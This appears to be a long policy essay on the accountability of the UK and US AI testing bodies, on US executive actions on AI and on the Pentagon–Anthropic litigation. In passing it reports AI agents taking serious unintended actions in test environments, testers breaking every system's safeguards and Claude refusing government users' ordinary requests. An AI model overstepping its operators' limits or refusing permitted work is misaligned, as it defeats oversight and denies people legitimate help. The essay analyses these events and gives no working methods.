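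Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible when the British institute began, told MPs in December 2023 that it had no law behind it because a law takes about a year on average and the next set of models would arrive within six months (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, transcript, 2023). She also said that every country would have to legislate on AI eventually. The time needed to pass a law was a good reason to start without one, but it gets weaker every year.

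Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models (PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*). After Labour won the election, the press reported plans for a bill that would make the companies' voluntary promises binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, more separate from ministers (Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*). ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the institute to become a regulator, says the government also promised, in its January 2025 response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, to make the institute a statutory body.

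Parliament could write the institute into law without giving it any statutory powers, only a duty to do research. That would still protect it from a minister who wanted to close it, but companies could go on refusing its requests.

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark (2025), then a technology minister, replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. She didn't say yes or no, and didn't mention the institute. When a peer asked that October about giving the institute binding functions, Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, also pointed to existing regulators.

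Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was more direct in February 2026. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the institute had better access to unreleased models than any other body in the world, and that he had seen no reason to change its design (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which British regulators could block a risky AI system before anyone used it. His only example was data law, which sets conditions for automated decisions. Most other regulators check a system's compliance with the law after its release. Before release, Britain therefore relies mainly on the institute, which can test a model but has no power to block it.

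### Access on other people's terms

Narayan's argument rested on the institute's access, some of which it lost seven months later. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time by not submitting its new model, Mythos 5.1. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI.

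Later that month the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British testers until American officials had examined them. A senior American official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this was the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

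Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that ministers had worked with the companies and the US government to keep the institute's access, and that the institute was now testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked him whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

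A British statute would have given the institute only limited power over foreign developers. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't easily force a company in San Francisco to send the model to London before releasing it in America. The company could also launch later in Britain, or not at all. The institute's bargaining power would therefore depend largely on how much the British market is worth to the developer.

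The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of powers to obtain models and to halt their deployment. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. The committee wanted a government accountable to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable. The MPs thought public experts had too little power over companies, which is nearly the opposite of what critics of technocracy fear.

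By then ministers were defending the existing design less firmly. Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, in September that the full range of interventions was under consideration. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the government would legislate "wherever necessary". But when Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out his own plans on 30 November, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Ministers did not promise a law for the institute in any of these statements.

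### Congress and the American centre

The American centre, CAISI, also tests models by agreement with their developers. Congress did not create the centre but appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, which is a limited authorisation. That is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to ABC News, although most leading developers are American.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the centre into law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, and it often appropriates less than it authorises.

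Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient for everything the bill asked the centre to do. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want a higher figure to endanger the bill. The British institute's current budget is about four times the $20 million figure and somewhat less than $100 million.

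After the vote, the bill still needed the approval of both chambers and, normally, the president's signature. Meanwhile, the executive could largely decide what to do with the centre. The committee's bill would have named it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but the administration soon gave it its present name.

By August the centre had also stopped publishing its evaluations, which made it harder for Congress to see what the centre was finding, and Congress began asking why. ABC News reported on 8 November that publication had still not resumed. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A testing body that relies on political support from the companies it tests has a conflict of interest, though those companies may have good reasons to want a competent tester, such as predictable treatment.

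Control of the centre has meanwhile been moving towards the White House. The Information reported that around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it. Cairncross's office later asked the companies to keep their models from the British. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed the planned move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press (in a story carried by ABC News) that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

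These accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they broadly agree. Some people think the change could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it plainly needs. Critics fear political interference with its findings. Congress can call Kratsios and Cairncross to testify because both hold posts that require Senate confirmation. But the arrangement is informal, so if someone suppressed an unwelcome finding, a congressional committee might have trouble learning whether it was the acting director, the Commerce Secretary or someone at the White House. With a written chain of command, members would at least know whom to ask.

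### How the institutes answer for their work

Bovens's three conditions for accountability give different results for the two bodies:

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Information: what it publishes | Some test results and research, and an investigation of its own testing incident | No evaluations since publication stopped |
| Debate: who can question it | Ministers answer for it in Parliament; committees and auditors can examine its work | Congressional committees and auditors; White House officials, informally |
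| Consequences: what follows from failure | Ministers can replace its leaders or change its remit | The administration can replace its leaders; Congress can change its funding |

The British institute publishes more about its findings than CAISI does, and this improves debate. In February 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, reminded Narayan that the institute's testers had got past every system's safeguards, and asked whether he was confident that Britain could cope with frontier AI. He answered that he would never say he felt "deeply confident". Members of Congress can't ask a comparable question about a recent CAISI evaluation until they find out what the centre found.

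Written parliamentary questions often achieve less. On 30 November David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked whether the Foreign Secretary had talked to his American counterparts about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model and about proposals to let the US government halt development on safety grounds. The minister Chris Elmore replied that Britain regularly discussed AI with the United States and that the institute was still testing the most capable models before release (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*). He didn't say whether either subject had come up.

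Select committees can press harder because their members ask follow-up questions. They can also summon witnesses and demand documents, but they have little power to punish those who refuse. When Dominic Cummings, the former director of the Vote Leave campaign, refused to give evidence to a committee, the Commons could do little more than formally admonish him in 2019. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but their majorities may hesitate to use them against a president of their own party.

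Auditors have better access to documents. Britain's National Audit Office can examine how a department spends its money, including what it spends on the institute, but is not allowed to question the merits of government policy. The US Government Accountability Office can investigate federal programmes at the request of Congress. Auditors could find out how many evaluations an institute finished, how long they took, and whether it followed its own procedures. They would need outside specialists to judge whether the tests were any good.

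Anyone can also file a freedom of information request, since both bodies belong to government departments. But British law exempts information that a company supplied in confidence, and it lets officials withhold material whose release would harm commercial interests if the public interest favours secrecy. American law similarly exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. In a 2019 case about grocery sales data, the Supreme Court ruled that agencies can withhold commercial information that a company keeps private and supplied under an assurance of privacy. Test results that reveal how a model works could easily fall under these exemptions. Neither law lets people demand records directly from an AI company.

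The British institute has few recorded failures, but in the summer of 2026 it was among several organisations whose AI agents took serious actions that their operators hadn't intended. The agents had all been working in testing or development environments, and the institute had deliberately given its own agent access to the internet. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It then began tightening its limits on internet access and introducing live monitoring of tests (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*).

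That was a fairly good response, and much better than concealment. But the institute investigated itself, and Narayan mentioned no outside inquiry in his statement to Parliament. He said that the organisations in these incidents had met their countries' cyber security standards, and that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. If both are true, meeting the standards was not enough, and an outside investigator might have asked why a government body set up to study such risks hadn't done more.

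### Weak powers and quiet influence

On paper, the safety institutes have not taken decisions about releasing models away from elected parliaments, because a company can decline a test and release its model anyway. When Anthropic left the British testers out, they had no legal way to insist on being included. Ministers can also change an institute's purpose without consulting its scientists.

Still, an adviser may affect a decision that someone else formally makes. Narayan described part of the institute's job as working with developers to strengthen a model's security before release. Suppose the testers privately tell a company that its model wrote working attack code in 12 of 50 attempts, and the company spends three weeks improving its filters before releasing the model. The company made the decision, but it might have decided differently without the test, and no MP would know about the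 conversation. Most people would welcome that delay, but some might object if the testers had instead pushed the company to make the model refuse ordinary questions about chemistry or politics.

There is firmer evidence that the institute influences ministers. On 29 November 2026, its directors at the time, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were highly uncertain about this. The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs and said that his new position on AI had come partly from the institute (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He had the letter published and answered questions about it himself. This is how expert advice is supposed to work in a democracy. But he had no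 statutory duty to publish the letter, so a later prime minister could keep a similar one secret.

The American centre is harder to judge because it sits inside the Commerce Department, which can coerce companies. The department administers export controls, which the government used against Anthropic's models in June 2026. A company that refuses a voluntary test might reasonably worry about how another part of the department would respond. The public evidence doesn't show that the centre's findings led to the June order, or to the changes the government had asked OpenAI to make to a model. If they did, the testers had a good deal of influence, although political officials gave the orders.

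To settle the matter, investigators would need to compare what testers told companies with what the companies did next, including any warnings they ignored. If a company delayed a release after a bad result, investigators would need to check whether it had already planned the delay. Without such records, the evidence favours the view that the British institute has not displaced Parliament. For CAISI, the evidence points more to power held by the executive than by experts, but the centre's silence makes that conclusion less secure.

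### The case for secrecy and its price

Some findings should stay secret, at least for a time. If testers discover a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, publishing it before the developer has fixed the flaw would help people trying to make one. Even naming the model might tell them where to look. Testers also have to protect their questions, because a developer could train a model on published ones and inflate its later results. And while testing is voluntary, a company may give less access to a tester whose published findings embarrass it. A law requiring access would largely remove this last reason for secrecy, but not the others.

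Testers can usually publish a result without revealing the method behind it. The British institute reported that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested, but it didn't give attackers working instructions. Computer security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately, allow a set period, such as ninety days, for repairs, and then publish. AI testers could follow a similar timetable, then name the model, say how serious the flaw was and explain what the company did about it. This won't work for everything, because instructions for making a pathogen are still dangerous after the developer has repaired the model, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

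None of these reasons obviously justifies a halt to all evaluations. The American centre published a detailed evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, and Congress would have learned something about later models too from an account that left out dangerous details. When a testing body publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found no flaws, companies repaired the flaws it found, officials ignored them, or nobody ran the tests. Tucker complained that bank supervisors asked the public to trust them until a bank failed, and much the same complaint applies here.

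Companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons, which can be hard to separate from safety reasons. In October 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, reported on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. The published version was redacted, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for the full report.

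Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Liam Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He said her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

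Byrne's criticism is a little unfair, because anyone worried about the pace of AI has a reason not to help Anthropic's rivals go faster. But his request largely addresses that worry, because showing a document in confidence to his committee's eleven members is very different from publishing it. Anthropic could still fear a leak, since MPs are not ordinarily security vetted. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already deals with a similar problem. It examines secret material from the spy agencies and publishes reports, but the prime minister can require it to remove passages that would harm the agencies' work. Members of such a committee could read an institute's unpublished results and find out whether a company had ignored a warning, without revealing how to break the model.

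## Whether decisions by an elected president count as democratic control

A British prime minister who defied a parliamentary committee would still need the support of the House of Commons, which can bring down a government at any time. An American president serves a fixed term, and Congress can remove him only by impeachment. The difference matters because President Trump and his appointees made most of the federal government's big decisions about AI between December 2025 and October 2026.

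Critics complain that nobody elected the safety experts or the company executives. That complaint doesn't work against Trump. But people disagree about whether winning an election is enough, or whether democratic control also requires legislation, public reasons and courts that can overrule the president. Congress had little to do with most of the decisions:

| Decision | Legal basis | Role of Congress |
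|---|---|---|
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | The president's authority over federal departments | None; the Senate had rejected a similar measure |
| Exclusion of Anthropic from military work, February and March 2026 | Two procurement statutes, cited after the announcement | Passed the statutes; received notice |
| Directive on Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | Probably a 2018 act on export controls | Passed the act |
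| Accord with AI companies, September 2026 | None needed, since it is voluntary | None; the Speaker attended |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | No statute created it | None |

### What an election authorises

Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, defended presidential control of government agencies in *Presidential Administration* (2001). She argued that a president answers to a national electorate, and that when he openly directs an agency, the public knows whom to blame. On this view, AI testers who report to the White House are more accountable than testers with no clear superior. But Kagan was writing about agencies that use powers Congress has given them, and her argument is much weaker when the president acts without such powers or gives his instructions in secret.

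A president may also claim more voter support for his decisions than his election shows. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, so voters could expect Trump to regulate AI companies lightly. But they had no notice that his government would force a company to withdraw a product or try to cut the company off from every military contractor.

In *Delegative Democracy* (1994), the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell described countries, many of them in Latin America, whose presidents treated an election victory as permission to govern as they saw fit until the next election. He considered these countries democracies but thought they lacked institutions able to check a president between elections. The next election is an especially weak check on Trump because the Constitution bars him from a third term, so voters can punish only his party.

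Congress can give the president a power by simple majority, but he can veto a bill to take it back, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. It therefore matters how broadly Congress words the original law.

### The order against state AI laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Five months later Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as protecting innovation from inconsistent and costly state rules. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws. States that kept such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft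 a federal bill that would override many state AI laws.

A president can direct federal departments, but he can't override a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law. The order left California's and New York's rules for frontier developers in force, although the threat of lawsuits may have discouraged other states from passing their own. That effect would be hard to measure, because legislators who drop a bill rarely say why.

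Supporters of the order have a reasonable point that California's legislature shouldn't in effect govern a national industry, since people in Ohio can't vote for its members. But the remedy for that is a federal law, and the Senate had just refused, almost unanimously, to stop the states. An elected president was using federal money and lawyers against laws passed by elected state legislatures, to pursue a policy the elected Senate had rejected.

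### The June directive

The letter that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented, and reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter.

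The government published neither the letter nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Congress allowed the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has used this power fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually by naming particular customers. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it applied to every foreign national.

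Congress probably didn't foresee this use of the power. Courts would also find it hard to check, because the act exempts such decisions from most of the ordinary judicial review of agency action. But a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

Lutnick withdrew the controls after eighteen days. According to Miller, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong people. He didn't explain what had changed, so voters had almost no information with which to judge the decision. Anthropic might have fixed the weakness, or officials might have decided that it had never been serious.

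A defender of the directive could argue with some force that officials needed to act before an attacker did, and that the government corrected itself faster than a legislature could have. But on the first day, Lutnick could have published which statute he was using and what kind of harm he feared. The method of getting around Fable's safeguards needed to stay secret, but these details would not have helped an attacker.

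Just Security also points out that nobody knew why the department had singled out Anthropic, which led some people to suspect a political motive. Public guidance would have allayed that suspicion. But without broader safety rules for AI, the department might have had no tool except private letters to individual companies, an awkward result for an administration that opposes regulation. A government with no general rules can still intervene, but only one company at a time, and the companies can't know in advance what will prompt it to act.

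Even the government's voluntary reviews of new models, set up by Trump's order of 2 June, were hard to follow because the framework for running them was confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates praised the administration's aims and asked the president to publish the framework.

### Threats, an accord and a task force

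Austin recounts that in September, after several AI executives had called for a slowdown, Trump threatened the frontier companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried one. No federal statute specifies how fast a company must develop AI. An agreement among rivals to slow down might break antitrust law, but a company that slowed down by itself would not obviously break any law.

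Later that month Trump hosted the signing of the voluntary accord, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Besides the companies' promises to police themselves, it expressed federal approval of regular meetings where they would agree on safety standards. Austin thinks this looks like a soft waiver of antitrust law. If so, the waiver is unreliable, because state attorneys general and injured customers can bring antitrust cases even if a president discourages his own officials from suing, and a later administration could take a different view.

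The morning after the signing, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), revealed that his agency had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks over possible harms to consumers. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI “Super Intelligence Force”*. He appointed Ferguson to it and gave it the job of managing the government's relations with the companies Ferguson was investigating.

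A president can gather officials and advisers without asking Congress, but only a statute can give the group power to make binding rules. Ferguson, however, already has legal powers at the FTC, and a company might find it hard to tell whether a suggestion from him came with the threat of a lawsuit. Congress can question him about his work at the FTC, but it would find it much harder to learn what members of the Force say to executives in private.

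Austin argues that the administration can approve the coordination it likes and reserve antitrust enforcement for coordination that slows development. She calls this undemocratic because officials have put their own preferences ahead of the public's, and polls do suggest that most Americans favour a pause. But defying polls doesn't by itself make a decision undemocratic. Elected leaders often do so, sometimes rightly, and voters can judge them for it later. Her objection to the process is more persuasive. Companies could read a law against slowing down, however strange, challenge it in court and campaign for its repeal, but they can't do any of this with a threat whose meaning depends on what the president wants at the time.

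### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, little of which the two sides dispute.

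In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons. He also said that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Meanwhile, both sides aired their views in public.

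On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they treat Anthropic as both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them.

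Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both men made these announcements on social media, and neither cited any legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*). Agencies with no part in warfare complied, including the housing finance regulator.

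Days later, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March that described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth notified congressional committees, as the law required, but he didn't tell them what less drastic measures the department had considered. The law allows an exclusion only when no such measure is reasonably available, so the notice didn't give members of Congress the information they would have needed to question the decision.

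### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had sent it two letters, each relying on a different statute, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The older statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

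In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had broken the older statute. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

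Michael had also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government offered no evidence of this in court. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it can't see, change or shut down a model after the department installs it, and that the department tests each new model first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. It then argued instead that it no longer trusted the company.

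In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. Anthropic argued that Trump likewise had no authority to ban it from every agency, but Judge Lin held that the company's passing references to procurement laws and Congress's control of spending weren't enough to prove this. She still blocked the agencies from carrying out the ban, because it violated Anthropic's rights.

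The appeals court in Washington, D.C. was more sympathetic to the government from the beginning. In April it refused to suspend the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department then reviewed its decision and upheld it in June.

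In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that the department couldn't be sure Claude would work when needed, because the restrictions Anthropic trains into it had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and because the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad. He rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the department had acted in response to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not its support for regulating AI.

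The two courts saw some of the same events very differently. Judge Lin found that when Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that Amodei had told the department before the designation that he had no objection to the operation abroad. Still, the rulings don't flatly contradict each other. A model trained to refuse some requests might fail a soldier even if its maker means no harm. The wording of the 2018 act arguably covers that possibility, while the older statute, which requires an adversary, does not.

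Katsas and Neomi Rao, the two judges in the majority, are Trump appointees. Karen Henderson, who dissented, was appointed by another Republican, George H. W. Bush, so the panel did not split by party. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Henderson called the department's conduct "spectacular overreach" at the same hearing, according to Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*.

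The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. It doesn't restore Hegseth's much wider ban on doing any business with Anthropic, which Judge Lin had found unlawful and the appeals court was not reviewing. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling still widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

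On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

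### Why a company shouldn't limit an elected government's military

Trump's insults can obscure the government's argument about democratic control. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that unelected executives should not decide the fate of the armed forces. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, argued more calmly to the appeals court that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argued that a supplier able to withhold or restrict vital technology creates a danger even if it intends no sabotage.

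If a manufacturer let the air force use its jet engines only on missions that the company's directors approved, most people would find this intolerable, including many who opposed the missions. If several suppliers did the same, a country's defence policy would depend partly on which of them had won the last contract. This worry is more serious for AI than for engines because few companies can build a frontier model.

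The best evidence for this view is Michael's account of a negotiating meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under fire shouldn't have to do that. Amodei's public position was less demanding. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

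But a supplier has a veto only if the buyer can't go elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The department could have ended the contract and hired one of them. Judge Lin said it was free to do so, and Anthropic had offered to help. The argument about civilian control therefore justifies refusing Anthropic's terms, but not forbidding a company that sells boots to the army to use Claude to answer customers' emails.

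### Why a government shouldn't punish a supplier for its terms

Where the law is silent or has gaps, "all lawful uses" largely means whatever the executive decides to do, although the phrase appeals because it sounds like deference to the legislature. Congress has never decided whether an AI system may choose and attack a target without a human decision. Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but a secretary can rewrite it. Congress has legislated on surveillance but left gaps. In 2024, the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, but the Senate never passed it.

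Neither side could cite a decision by Congress on the two uses. Amodei had no public mandate for his limits, and Hegseth had only the general mandate of an elected administration. A general mandate is still better than none, so his view should normally decide what the military does. But Anthropic was declining to sell its own product for those two uses, which companies may ordinarily do. It wasn't asking to set the rules for the military's other suppliers. The department's response went well beyond choosing a supplier. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes that the department invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

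Punishing a company for its speech is harder to defend than the dispute over contract terms. Voters can't judge how a president uses AI in war or surveillance if the people who understand the technology are afraid to talk about it. Thirty-eight people working in AI told the California court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. When Judge Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer would not answer yes or no. A president who can ruin a company for criticising him can weaken the elections that are supposed to keep him accountable.

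An unelected judge can help protect democracy from an elected president, because when she enforces a statute, she holds him to limits that an elected Congress set. In the free speech ruling, however, she was enforcing the Constitution, and not even Congress could have authorised the retaliation she found. People who believe that democracy means only majority rule will object to that, but they would still have to explain how a majority could change its mind about the president's AI policy without hearing from his critics.

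A judge can rule that the Pentagon punished Anthropic unlawfully, but can't decide whether a drone should be allowed to choose whom it kills. If Congress passed a law on that question, Anthropic could still decline to sell, but it would no longer be setting a limit that legislators had avoided setting. And when the Pentagon asked another company to accept all lawful uses, both would know which uses were excluded.

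## What the public wants and how far it is heard

Congress has voted on few of the big questions about advanced AI, so many people look to opinion polls to learn what voters would choose. Austin, for example, relies on polls when she says the administration has put its own preferences ahead of the public's. The public can also be heard through elections and panels of ordinary citizens, which, unlike polls, can in principle give somebody power or take it away.

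### What the polls found

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans thought companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI development, while 9% opposed the idea. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The interviews took place just before Trump and the companies signed their voluntary accord, so the results don't show what people thought of it.

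Other American polls had similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Republicans (54%) and Democrats (76%) chose "too quickly". In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of 1,690 adults wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% thought the federal government should be able to block a risky one.

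Austin also cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place. The second figure is hard to interpret because it covers both AI development and data centres, and a person could oppose a data centre near their home without having an opinion about AI safety.

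British opinion looks similar. In a survey of 3,513 UK residents published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in March 2025, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. More than 75% wanted government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone, to oversee AI safety. The survey covered everyday uses such as facial recognition as well as chatbots, so it is weaker evidence of views on frontier models than the American polls are. Still, large majorities in both countries support a power to block dangerous AI, which neither government's AI testing body has.

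### Are experts more cautious than the public?

In April 2025 the Pew Research Center published a comparison of what the public and AI experts think about AI. It surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts in the following weeks. The experts lived in the United States and had written for or spoken at AI conferences. The comparison is relevant to a suggestion critics of safety experts sometimes make, that a small, fearful group is imposing its caution on everyone else.

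| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Worry more that government will regulate too little than too much | 58% | 56% |

The public was far more pessimistic about AI than the experts, but the two groups had almost the same view of regulation. If the American government replaced its AI advisers with randomly chosen people, it would probably hear more worry about AI and similar support for regulation.

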